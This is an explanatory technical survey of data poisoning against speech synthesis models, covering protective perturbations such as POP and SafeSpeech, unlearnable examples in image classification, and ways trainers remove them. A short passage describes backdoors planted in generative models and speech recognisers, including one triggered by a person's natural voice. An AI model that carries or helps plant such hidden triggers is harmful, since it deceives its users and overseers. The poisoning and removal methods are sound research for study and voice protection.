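# Data poisoning against speech synthesis models

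## What does it mean to poison the training data of a speech synthesis model?

Speech synthesis is the artificial production of human speech. A text-to-speech (TTS) model turns written text into spoken audio, and recent ones can imitate a particular person's voice from a fairly small amount of recorded speech. People use these models for dubbing, voice assistants and accessibility tools, but criminals also use them for impersonation. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals used a cloned voice of a German chief executive to persuade a British energy executive to transfer €220,000.

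Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves worse or differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the poisoner in its taxonomy as an adversary who inserts or modifies training samples. With voice data, the poisoner is often the person who was recorded. For example, someone who posts videos of themselves adds a small signal, called a perturbation, to each soundtrack before uploading it. Listeners still recognise the voice and understand the words. A stranger then downloads the videos and fine-tunes a TTS model on the audio, which means training an existing model further on this small new dataset. If the perturbation works, the resulting model produces noise or garbled speech.

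*Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP), which keeps the added signal faint. Faintness is a design choice, and *SceneGuard* (2025) instead proposes audible background noise like that naturally heard in a café or on a street.

Researchers in this area call the person who alters the recordings the "defender" and the person who trains on them the "attacker", which is the reverse of how work on poisoning usually uses these terms. Calling them the "defender" and the "trainer" is less confusing.

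### How a TTS model learns a voice

Many of the experiments on poisoned speech use VITS or a close relative. *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech* (Kim, Kong and Son, 2021) introduced the model. Listeners rated its speech 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.46 for real recordings of the same speaker. Earlier systems often had two separately trained parts. The first turned text into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound, and the second, called a vocoder, turned the spectrogram into audio. In VITS, all the parts are trained together, and the decoder generates the audio as a vocoder would.

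A training item is a recording and its transcript. Software converts the transcript into phonemes, the basic sounds of the language. The recording is a waveform, stored as about 22,000 numbers, called samples, per second. A Fourier transform cuts the waveform into overlapping slices, one starting every 256 samples, and measures the energy at each frequency in each slice. The result is a linear spectrogram. Grouping its frequencies into 80 bands, spaced roughly to match how people hear pitch, gives a mel-spectrogram.

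One training step then goes like this:

1. The posterior encoder takes the linear spectrogram and produces a sequence of latent vectors, $z$, one for each slice of the recording. These are a compressed description of the sound.
2. The decoder turns the latent vectors back into a waveform.
3. The prior encoder takes only the phonemes and predicts what the latent vectors should look like, as a probability distribution.
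4. An alignment search matches phonemes to slices. Nobody has marked where each sound begins, so the algorithm finds the most likely assignment that keeps the phonemes in order and skips none.
5. A duration predictor learns from that alignment how long each phoneme lasts.
6. A discriminator, a second network that training sets against the decoder, tries to tell the decoder's audio from the real recording.

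The posterior encoder and the discriminator are used only during training. To synthesize speech, the model predicts durations from the text, samples latent vectors from the prior encoder's distribution and decodes them. Whatever it has learned about the voice must therefore be stored in the components that perform these steps.

The training penalty for everything except the discriminator is a plain sum of five losses:

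$$L = L_{recon} + L_{kl} + L_{dur} + L_{adv} + L_{fm}$$

- **Reconstruction**, $L_{recon} = \|x_{mel} - \hat{x}_{mel}\|_1$, adds up the absolute differences between the mel-spectrograms of the real and the generated audio. It rewards putting the right energy in the right band at the right moment.
- **KL divergence** compares the latent vectors that come from the audio with the distribution predicted from the text. It rewards agreement between them. Without it the decoder could copy recordings well and still be useless when given text alone.
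- **Duration** rewards realistic timing, including its natural variation.
- **Adversarial**, $L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}[(D(G(z)) - 1)^2]$, where $G$ is the decoder and $D$ the discriminator, rewards audio that the discriminator scores as real (a score of 1).
- **Feature matching** compares the discriminator's internal activations on the real and the generated audio, layer by layer. It rewards similarity there as well as in the spectrogram.

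The recording is both the input to the posterior encoder and the target for the reconstruction, adversarial and feature-matching losses. If a defender has altered the file, both the input and the target contain the perturbation. The targets for the duration loss also come from the audio, but they are whole-number counts from a hard alignment, so a tiny change in the waveform does not change the loss smoothly.

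To save time and memory, Kim and colleagues don't decode whole recordings at every step. They feed the decoder a random window of 32 latent vectors, about 0.37 seconds of speech, and compare the result with the matching piece of the recording. A five-second clip holds about thirteen such windows end to end, and over many passes the random windows cover all of it. Where a perturbation is placed therefore matters. In most of the POP experiments on VITS-type models, Zhang and colleagues altered one patch of each recording and then trained on that same patch, which helps the defender but which a real trainer has no reason to do.

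*Lightweight and High-Fidelity End-to-End Text-to-Speech with Multi-Band Generation* (2022) introduced MB-iSTFT-VITS, a faster variant of VITS that generates the waveform with less computation. Researchers studying poisoning often use it because it is light enough to run many experiments on.

### Fine-tuning and zero-shot cloning

Kim and colleagues trained VITS from scratch on about 24 hours of speech from one speaker. Few people who want to copy a stranger's voice have that much audio of it, so they start from a pretrained model. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to copy a voice with such a model.

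Fine-tuning changes the model's weights using a few minutes or more of the target's speech. The smallest set in the POP experiments had 117 recordings, totalling 16 minutes. The trainer also needs transcripts, which audio scraped from the web rarely has, so in practice a speech recogniser produces them. The workflow of GPT-SoVITS, an open-source cloning tool, uses OpenAI's recogniser Whisper for this, and ByteDance's commercial cloning service transcribes the audio its customers upload.

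Zero-shot cloning does not change the model's weights. The user gives the model a short reference clip along with the text, and the model imitates the voice in the clip. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent open models that work this way and found that similarity to the speaker rises steeply as the clip grows to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, then levels off.

The distinction determines whether there is any training to poison. VITS supports only fine-tuning, so someone who wants a new voice from it has to train it on that voice. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of fine-tuning on BERT-VITS2, a descendant of VITS with a language model attached. On a scale where 1 means identical voice features, similarity to the target speaker was 0.604 after fine-tuning on clean recordings and 0.049 without fine-tuning. The gap somewhat overstates the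 effect, because the released weights did not load completely without fine-tuning. Still, a model cannot imitate a speaker if it has never been trained on their voice and takes no reference clip.

With zero-shot cloning, by contrast, the user can skip training. A perturbation in the reference clip may still spoil the cloned speech, but it acts on a model that is already trained, so it is a different kind of manipulation from poisoning the training data.

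### Unlearnable examples, adversarial examples and triggers

An unlearnable example is a training item altered so that a model trained on it learns little that works on clean data. The idea comes from image classification, where the standard method is to add error-minimising noise, a perturbation that lowers the training loss on an item so that little seems left to learn from it. POP and SafeSpeech both adapt this method to speech.

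An adversarial example is an input altered to make an already trained model err. NIST classifies this as evasion, an attack at deployment. Two voice-protection tools of this type, AntiFake and AttackVC, alter a recording so that a cloning model's encoder extracts another person's vocal character. The cloned speech is then clear but sounds like someone else. SafeSpeech considers this only a partial defence, because a fraudster can still use a clear synthetic voice or look for a victim whose voice it resembles.

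In practice the two categories overlap, because "unlearnable" and "adversarial" describe what a perturbation is for, and it can also have other effects. AntiFake, for example, was designed to prevent zero-shot cloning, but when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on recordings treated with it, similarity to the speaker fell by more than half compared with clean recordings.

Trigger-based poisoning, also called a backdoor, requires the attacker to act both during training and when the trained model is used. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) gives a simple example. The attacker synthesises a short sound, inserts it into some of the training recordings and relabels them as angry. The trained model classifies ordinary speech well, but it labels a happy utterance as angry when the attacker adds the same sound.

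TTS models can also contain backdoors. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari et al., 2025) presents a framework for planting hidden behaviour in several kinds of generative model, including text-to-speech, while keeping general performance high enough to rank well on public leaderboards. A backdoored model has to work convincingly until the cue appears. This is almost the opposite of what someone protecting a voice needs, because a model fine-tuned on unlearnable speech should fail to reproduce the protected voice every time, without any cue.

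NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both training data and test data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) presents a backdoor in speech recognisers that does not need control of test data. Its trigger is a particular person's natural voice, so the target activates it by talking and the attacker need not do anything once the model is in use. With as little as two minutes of the target's speech, the backdoor fired on 90.2% of attempts in the recogniser Whisper-medium and 97.0% in another, Parakeet, and rarely or never fired for other people.

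By these definitions, POP is, in its developers' words, "clean-label and triggerless" poisoning. Clean-label means that the poisoner does not control the labels, which for speech are the transcript and the speaker's identity. People disagree about whether protective noise counts as poisoning, partly because its users want to spoil the synthesis of one voice and not the whole model.

### The threat model

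A threat model sets out what each side can do and what each side knows. For POP and SafeSpeech it goes roughly as follows.

The defender can change only the audio, and only before posting it. The trainer controls the transcript, the training code and the choice of model. E2E-VGuard partly targets the text, but it does this by perturbing the audio so that a speech recogniser transcribes the wrong words. The trainer then fine-tunes on audio paired with incorrect text. POP and SafeSpeech assume that the trainer has the correct transcript.

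The defender also does not know which model the trainer will use. In NIST's terms, this is close to a black-box attack, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of the target system. The defender usually computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and hopes the surrogate is similar enough to the trainer's model for the effect to carry over, a property called transferability. For its headline figures, POP computed the perturbation on the same model that it then fine-tuned, which is an easier setting. It tested transfer separately. SafeSpeech computed perturbations on one surrogate, BERT-VITS2, and tested them against several other models, which is closer to what a real defender faces.

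The trainer has more freedom. They can pick any model and settings, run noise-removal software, compress or filter the audio, and train in ways meant to resist perturbations. If the result is bad they may work out why, throw the model away and start again from the original weights.

Both papers assume that the trainer has no unaltered recordings of the speaker, which greatly helps the defender. This assumption is false for anyone who has been posting videos for years. Altering a new upload doesn't change the earlier ones, and the defender cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded. SafeSpeech did mix clean and altered recordings in one training set, but the clean ones came from four other people, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a trainer has clean and altered speech from the same person.

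Much of this framing comes from one group. Zhisheng Zhang is first author of the POP, SafeSpeech and E2E-VGuard papers, which share several co-authors. Kamel and colleagues note that audio poisoning lacks standard benchmarks and threat models, so there is not yet much to check the group's assumptions against.

### How researchers measure the damage

Some metrics rate the speech the fine-tuned model produces, and others rate the altered recordings it was fine-tuned on. A defender wants the model's speech to score badly and the recordings to score well. Papers differ in which direction they mark as "better", so it helps to check whose success a figure refers to. In the table, "good" means good audio.

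| Metric | Applied to | A good value | A bad value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | model output | 21.9% | 127.3% |
| Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) | model output | 5.8 | 13.6 |
| Speaker similarity (SIM) | model output | 0.604 | 0.204 |
| Mean opinion score (MOS) | model output | 4.50 of 5 | 0.18 of 5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | altered recording | 17.9 dB | 0 dB |
| PESQ | altered recording | 3.55 | near 1 |

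The WER, MCD and MOS values before and after poisoning come from the POP experiments with MB-iSTFT-VITS, in the convenient same-model, same-patch setting. The SIM values come from SafeSpeech's results for BERT-VITS2. The good SNR and PESQ values come from POP's results for VITS, and the bad ones are reference points.

**WER** comes from running a speech recogniser on the audio and comparing its transcript with the true text:

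$$\text{WER} = 100 \cdot \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, missing and extra words, and $N$ is the number of words in the text. Silence scores 100%, since every word is missing. A score above 100% requires extra words, which a recogniser can produce when it transcribes noise. Even the real recordings in the POP test scored 14%, so some of the errors come from the recogniser itself and a score of zero is unrealistic.

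**MCD** measures how much the spectra of synthetic and real speech differ in shape, after stretching the two in time to line them up. It combines differences in wording, vocal character and timing, so a high value indicates that something is wrong but doesn't identify which of these is responsible.

**SIM** is the cosine similarity between voice features that a speaker-recognition network extracts from two recordings. SafeSpeech counts a SIM above 0.25 as a successful clone. A low SIM can mean clear speech in the wrong voice or no speech at all, so it needs to be read alongside WER.

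**MOS** is the average rating that human listeners give. Kim and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, while the POP and SafeSpeech listening tests used 0 to 5, so scores from the two scales can't be compared exactly. A score of 0.18, for example, is possible only on the 0 to 5 scale.

**SNR** compares the loudness of the original speech with that of the perturbation. At 0 dB they are equally loud, and at 17.9 dB the speech has about 60 times the power of the perturbation. **PESQ** (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) automatically estimates how good a degraded recording would sound to a listener, on a scale from about 1 to 4.5.

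SNR in particular is a rough guide to what people notice. A loud sound can hide a quieter one at a nearby frequency, an effect called masking, so two recordings with the same SNR can differ a good deal in how noisy they sound. E2E-VGuard uses this effect by shifting its perturbation to where louder sound masks it.

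## How do unlearnable examples work in image classification?

An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and picks one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "ship". *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced error-minimising noise, which alters photographs too slightly for people to notice but can ruin a classifier trained on them. Much of the research on this noise uses CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Random guessing scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, and a good classifier scores about 95%.

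### The min-min objective

Ordinary training changes a network's weights, $\theta$, to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions match the labels. Huang and colleagues choose the perturbation to lower the same loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the surrogate model, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label. The constraint limits the change in each colour value to $\epsilon$, which for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Adversarial training, a common way to make classifiers resistant to altered inputs, is instead a min-max problem, in which the weights are chosen to lower the loss and the perturbation is chosen to raise it.

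Solving for the weights and the noise at once is impractical, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Train a randomly initialised surrogate for a few steps (ten for CIFAR-10) on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the noise on every image, using $x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$. This moves each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any change larger than $\epsilon$. Each image gets 20 such adjustments.
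3. Go back to step 1, and stop once the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images.

Changing the minus sign to a plus gives projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to make adversarial examples. The surrogate trains only in short bursts, presumably because if it already recognised the images, its loss would be low and the noise could do little to reduce it further. The speech methods use a simpler version with a single loop.

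The steps above produce sample-wise noise, a separate pattern for every image. Huang and colleagues also made class-wise noise, in which all images of a class share one pattern. Sample-wise noise cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 94.8% to 19.9%, and class-wise noise cut it to 16.4%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, class-wise noise cut accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%. Noise computed on ResNet-18 also worked on other networks, though less well on some. For example, sample-wise noise left the older VGG-11 with 29.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

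These figures are for training sets in which every image carries noise. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the images and left the rest clean, the network reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for a network trained on only the clean 20%. So the altered images added little to what the network learned, but they didn't stop it from learning from the clean ones.

Someone protecting their own photographs cares more about one class than about the whole dataset, so Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face collection. The trained network recognised those 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. But it was still good at judging whether two photographs showed the same person from the group of 50, because it had learned general facial features from everyone else's photographs.

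### Why a low loss leaves little to learn

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the idea. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each image has a real feature $r$ and an added cue $c$. The margin is

$$m = y\,(w_r r + w_c c),$$

which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the model is more confident. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight on the real feature by

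$$\Delta w_r = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \cdot y\,r.$$

The fraction in the middle is the gradient weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and falls to about 0.007 if the cue raises the margin to 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $y\,r = 1$, the real feature's weight then grows by 0.0007 per step instead of 0.05, about 75 times more slowly. Clean test images don't contain the cue, so the model has to classify them using the real feature, whose weight has barely grown.

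A faint cue can produce a margin that large because it is spread over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the noise shifts each of them by 8/255 in the direction that increases the margin, weights of magnitude 0.052 are enough to give a margin of 5.

In the two-input example, the trainer's model must learn the cue before the cue can suppress anything else. The model begins with $w_c$ near zero, so at first the cue adds nothing to the margin and the real feature gets its full gradient. Huang and colleagues say the model behaves as if there were "nothing" to learn from the altered images, which is only partly right in this example. They accept that the model learns the cue when the noise is class-wise, because such noise has an obvious link to the label. With sample-wise noise, where every image has its own pattern, they thought the model simply ignores images whose loss is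 already low.

### Raising the loss also works

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the reverse. They trained a network on clean images, froze its weights $\theta^*$ and searched for noise that makes its loss as high as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

This is an ordinary adversarial example added to a training set with its original label. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, new networks trained on such images reached 6.25% accuracy, compared with 19.85% for Huang's noise and 90.5% for random noise of the same size.

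The results for error-maximising noise are hard to reconcile with the "nothing left to learn" account, because this noise begins with a high loss and so gives a strong training signal. In the logistic example, a margin of −5 gives a gradient weight of 0.993. The networks did learn from the altered images, and by the end of training they classified 99.99% of them correctly. On the unaltered originals they scored about 6%, which is below chance, so they must have learned something systematically wrong.

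Fowl and colleagues argue that the noise works because it contains real features of another class. To a network, a dog picture with this noise has many of the features of a cat, but it is still labelled "dog". When they pushed every dog picture towards "cat", a new network trained on the altered pictures labelled clean cats as dogs. When they instead gave the altered images the labels that the original network assigned to them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

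Huang and colleagues found that sample-wise error-maximising noise did not stop learning. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) points to the number of PGD steps as the reason Fowl and colleagues got a different result, since Huang's experiment used 20 and Fowl's used 250. Data augmentation may also have contributed, because Fowl and colleagues applied it while computing the noise.

### The shortcut account

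Noise that lowers the loss (error-minimising) and noise that raises it (error-maximising) both work, so the two may have something in common. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for a shared property by studying the noise without the images. They gave each perturbation its image's label and trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, to predict that label. The classifier fitted error-minimising noise with 100% accuracy and error-maximising noise with 91.5% to 100%, depending on the variant, but reached only 49.9% on the clean images.

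The perturbations are almost linearly separable by class. Even sample-wise noise, which Huang and colleagues believed had no explicit link to the label, has a very simple one. Yu and colleagues concluded that the noise is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not afterwards. Shortcuts also occur naturally, as when a network recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the grass is missing.

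Separability could still have been a side effect, so they also built separable noise from scratch. Their program draws random points in clusters, one cluster per class, turns each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels, and scales the result down until it is hard to see. It uses no surrogate model or loss function. This noise reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 13.5%. Generating it for the ImageNet subset took under three seconds, compared with nearly eight hours for error-minimising noise. Without the patches, the random crops and flips used in normal training defeated the noise.

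The shortcut account also explains what the logistic example leaves out. The network learns the cue first because the cue is simple, and only after that is the loss too low to train anything else.

### What the networks learn anyway

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, raised two objections to this account. The first is a counterexample, autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule generates each pixel value from neighbouring ones. A linear classifier fits this noise with only 39.6% accuracy, compared with 53.9% on clean images in the same test, yet networks trained on images with this noise reach only 13.8% accuracy. Linear separability is therefore not necessary for the noise to work, although Yu's synthetic noise shows that it is sufficient. A small two-layer convolutional network does separate autoregressive noise, so the result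 is consistent with a looser version of the account, in which the noise only has to be simple.

Their other objection is that networks trained on altered images still learn useful features of the images, even though the networks' own predictions make no good use of them. To test this, they froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned only the noise, accuracy should have been no better than the 36.0% reached with an untrained network. It was 70.0% for Fowl's noise and 58.7% for autoregressive noise.

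This evidence is weakest for error-minimising noise, the kind that the speech researchers borrowed. The sample-wise version gave 39.6%, barely above the untrained network, and the class-wise version gave 34.1%, slightly below it. Fowl's noise is made of real image features, which helps explain its high figure. Each figure is also the best reached at any point in training. With autoregressive noise, the network learned useful features in the first few passes over the data and lost them with further training.

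The method would not help a trainer much in practice either. Fowl and colleagues reached 82.3% by training normally on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, which is also 5,000 images. The finding matters more for privacy, since a model can learn information about protected pictures even when its training appears to have failed.

Researchers still debate the explanation. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes one based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. All of these accounts concern networks that predict labels, so they may not apply to a model that generates sound.

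### Attempts to remove the effect

The first serious weakness of unlearnable examples was adversarial training, which adds fresh worst-case noise to the images at every step so that the network can't rely on any pattern fainter than that noise. Huang and colleagues reported in their original paper that adversarial training restored accuracy to about 85%. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced a min-min-max objective, which optimizes the protective noise to keep the loss low even after adversarial training has added its own. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then changed some settings of adversarial training and got 87.1% accuracy with the images protected this way, about what the same procedure achieves with clean ones.

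They also introduced a cheaper method, orthogonal projection. It trains a linear classifier on the altered images, whose weights come to resemble the noise, and then removes from every image whatever lies along those weights. Their results on CIFAR-10, as test accuracy in per cent, were:

| Noise in the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
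| None | 94.4 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.6 | 85.6 | 65.2 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.5 | 85.6 | 90.0 |
| Fowl's noise | 8.0 | 85.3 | 14.7 |
| Autoregressive | 13.8 | 84.1 | 13.0 |

Adversarial training works in every row of the table, but it is slow and lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points even on clean images. The drop is larger on harder data. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.1% to 47.9% for a larger network on the full ImageNet.

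Augmentation, which varies the images during training, is a milder countermeasure. Huang and colleagues tested Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and accuracy rose to 58.5% with sample-wise noise but only 17.6% with class-wise noise. Sharing one pattern across a class therefore makes the noise harder to remove by blending, but also much easier to find and subtract. More recent work on augmentation includes *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

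Compression is the simplest countermeasure, because JPEG discards fine detail and the noise is mostly fine detail. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it against several kinds of noise in *When Priors Backfire*. With one of them, Game Unlearnable Examples, a pretrained network reached only 23.2% accuracy. Saving the images at JPEG quality 90, a mild setting, raised that to 60.9%.

### Certified unlearnability

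Test accuracy shows how one network did in one training run, and a better-informed trainer may do better. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024; published at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xue and colleagues tested a recovery attack on a network trained on images altered with error-minimising noise. They fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, allowing only tiny changes to its weights, and accuracy rose from around 10% to nearly 80%. The attack shows that very small weight changes can be enough to make a failed network work. It doesn't show that the altered images helped, because Fowl's 82.3% from a clean tenth alone was at least as good.

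They therefore looked for an upper limit on the accuracy a trainer could reach, which they call $(q,\eta)$-learnability. The calculation starts from the weights $\hat\theta$ of a surrogate trained on the altered data and considers the weights in

$$\hat\Theta = \{\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta + v,\ \sigma^2 I),\ \|v\|_2 \le \eta\}.$$

The certificate covers weights produced by shifting the surrogate's weights by at most $\eta$ in any direction and then adding random noise. It gives an upper bound on the clean accuracy of these weights, with $q$ setting the share of random draws that the bound must cover. It assumes nothing about the training method, but it applies only if the trainer's weights end up in this region, and the defender cannot know whether a stranger's will. Wang, Xue and colleagues designed image noise to lower this bound and reduced it by up to 18.9% on ImageNet.

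*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tries to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the data. Training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.2% accuracy, and adding altered images lowered this to 69.7%. In earlier mixed sets, images altered with Huang's noise had been close to useless for training, but they had not reduced accuracy in this way.

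### Pretrained models

Nearly all of the experiments described so far train a network from random weights. People who clone voices start from a pretrained model, so the image results most relevant to speech come from two 2026 studies that also start from pretrained models.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 images. With Huang's class-wise noise, the network reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 16.4% for a network trained from scratch and 84.1% for the pretrained network on clean images. Another method, Transferable Unlearnable Examples, lost almost all its effect, and the pretrained network reached 82.7%. A pretrained network already has good features for telling objects apart, so the noise is no longer the easiest thing to learn. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the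 noise gradually regained its effect.

Computing Huang's noise on a pretrained surrogate hardly helped, with accuracy still at 59.8%, so Li and colleagues had to change the objective. Their method, BAIT, trains the noise for "cat" to make a network classify pictures of other things, such as dogs and ships, as "cat". The defender then adds this noise to the real cat pictures. The noise is strong enough to override what a picture shows, so a pretrained network can get the label from the noise alone. Accuracy fell to 14.4%, and was only 15.9% after JPEG compression at quality 90. Only the harshest setting, quality 10, raised it to 68.1%, and that visibly damages the pictures.

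In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that when trainers freeze part of the pretrained network, accuracy depends heavily on which part they freeze. With autoregressive noise, freezing the first two of the network's four blocks gave 79.3% accuracy, and freezing the last two gave 12.4%. They argue that the early layers filter out the noise because they have learned to respond to the broad shapes of natural images, while the noise is mostly finer detail. In the frozen early layers, the features of a clean image and its altered copy had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so very little of the noise reached the layers that were still learning.

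Wang, Ni and colleagues also computed noise for one set of pretrained weights. The noise held accuracy to 28% when the trainer started from those weights, but accuracy was 45% or higher when the trainer started from others.

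## How are the altered recordings made?

Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP) and SafeSpeech both compute their noise on a pretrained TTS model whose weights stay fixed. They start from Huang's idea of choosing a perturbation that lowers the training loss. But a TTS model is much slower to train than a classifier and has several losses instead of one, so most of the design work goes into picking a loss and saving time.

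### Pivotal Objective Perturbation

Huang's algorithm alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise. For POP, Zhang and colleagues dropped the training half, because updating a large TTS model over and over takes too long. The defender freezes the surrogate's weights $\theta$ and solves only the inner problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L_{recon}\big(G_\theta(x+\delta),\,x\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

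Here $x$ is the recording, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $G_\theta$ is the surrogate. The procedure for one recording is:

1. Give the surrogate the transcript and the altered recording, and let it generate audio.
2. Compute the reconstruction loss between the generated audio and the original recording.
3. Work backwards through the surrogate to find how each sample of the waveform affects that loss. Ordinary training does the same calculation for the weights.
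4. Move each sample a small step $\eta$ in whichever direction lowers the loss, and clip any total change larger than $\epsilon$.
5. Repeat 200 times.

Steps 3 and 4 are projected gradient descent (PGD), with the sign chosen to lower the loss:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Clamp}\big(\delta - \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L_{recon}),\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\big)$$

Dropping the training half can make the noise less effective against the trainer's model. Huang's version computes the noise on a surrogate that keeps changing, which helps it work on other weights too. POP uses only one set of weights, but the trainer's model moves away from its starting point with every step of fine-tuning. Self-ensemble protection, an image method that Zhang and colleagues used as a comparison for SafeSpeech, is a compromise that computes the noise on several checkpoints saved during the surrogate's training.

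### What a limit of 8/255 means for sound

Both methods set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, the value Huang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The 255 comes from images, where each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and it has no special meaning for audio. Samples of a waveform usually run from −1 to 1, so the limit is about 0.031 of the maximum amplitude. In a 16-bit audio file, which has 32,768 steps on each side of zero, that is about 1,028 steps. In decibels it is

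$$20 \log_{10}(8/255) \approx -30.1,$$

so the perturbation peaks at 30 dB below the loudest sound the file can hold.

The limit is relative to the file's maximum amplitude, not to the level of the speech. If the speech has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation that uses the full $\pm\epsilon$ at every sample gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 10 dB. If the same speech were recorded more quietly, at an average of 0.03, the perturbation would be slightly louder than the voice. In the pauses between words, there is no speech to mask it. So $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation but is a poor measure of how noticeable it is.

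Doubling $\epsilon$ raises the maximum level of the perturbation by 6 dB. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on recordings altered with SafeSpeech, speaker similarity was 0.302 at $\epsilon$ = 4/255, 0.204 at 8/255 and 0.093 at 16/255. By their threshold of 0.25, the quietest setting does not prevent cloning.

### Choosing the loss

VITS has five training losses, and a defender could try to lower any of them, or their sum. The duration loss is the easiest to rule out. Its targets come from aligning the recording with the phonemes, so it isn't fully independent of the waveform, although Zhang and colleagues describe it that way. But the targets are whole numbers that a tiny change in the waveform normally doesn't alter, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use this loss to adjust the recording.

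One experiment compared the losses by generating a separate perturbation for each and fine-tuning VITS on a single speaker's recordings. The perturbation for the duration loss was zero, which left the recordings unchanged. Lowering the reconstruction loss damaged the trained model most, but lowering the adversarial or feature-matching loss also did a lot of damage.

The main argument against these two alternatives is that they need a discriminator, which some models don't have. One such model is GlowTTS, which was used in the same experiments and outputs mel-spectrograms, leaving the waveform to a separate vocoder. In contrast, a defender can compute the reconstruction loss on any surrogate that outputs audio or spectrograms, by measuring the distance between spectrograms, though the trainer's model may not minimise that loss. GlowTTS learns by maximising the likelihood of the real spectrogram,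 so noise that lowers a surrogate's reconstruction loss doesn't directly lower GlowTTS's training loss.

For SafeSpeech, Zhang and colleagues turned this reasoning into three principles for choosing a loss: a perturbation has to be able to lower it, it should be usable across different TTS models, and it should be easy to lower, for example by falling quickly during optimisation. They tested the third principle on BERT-VITS2, whose generator has eight losses, by optimising perturbations for a batch of ten recordings. The mel-spectrogram loss, their name for the reconstruction loss, fell from 98.8 to 16.7 and had nearly levelled off by the 40th of 100 passes, while the others hardly moved.

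This evidence is weaker than it looks because the mel loss also started highest, so comparing absolute drops favours it. In the POP experiments, the adversarial and feature-matching losses gave strong protection on VITS, which suggests that a loss doesn't have to fall sharply for the resulting noise to do harm.

A more direct test is to lower all the losses together and see whether that works better than the mel loss alone. On four models, SafeSpeech's developers found that it worked worse. These are the word error rates (WER) of the fine-tuned models in per cent, where higher means better protection:

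| Fine-tuned model | Noise from all losses | Noise from mel loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 72.4 | 81.5 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 64.4 | 73.8 |
| VITS | 64.6 | 87.8 |
| GlowTTS | 95.6 | 104.9 |

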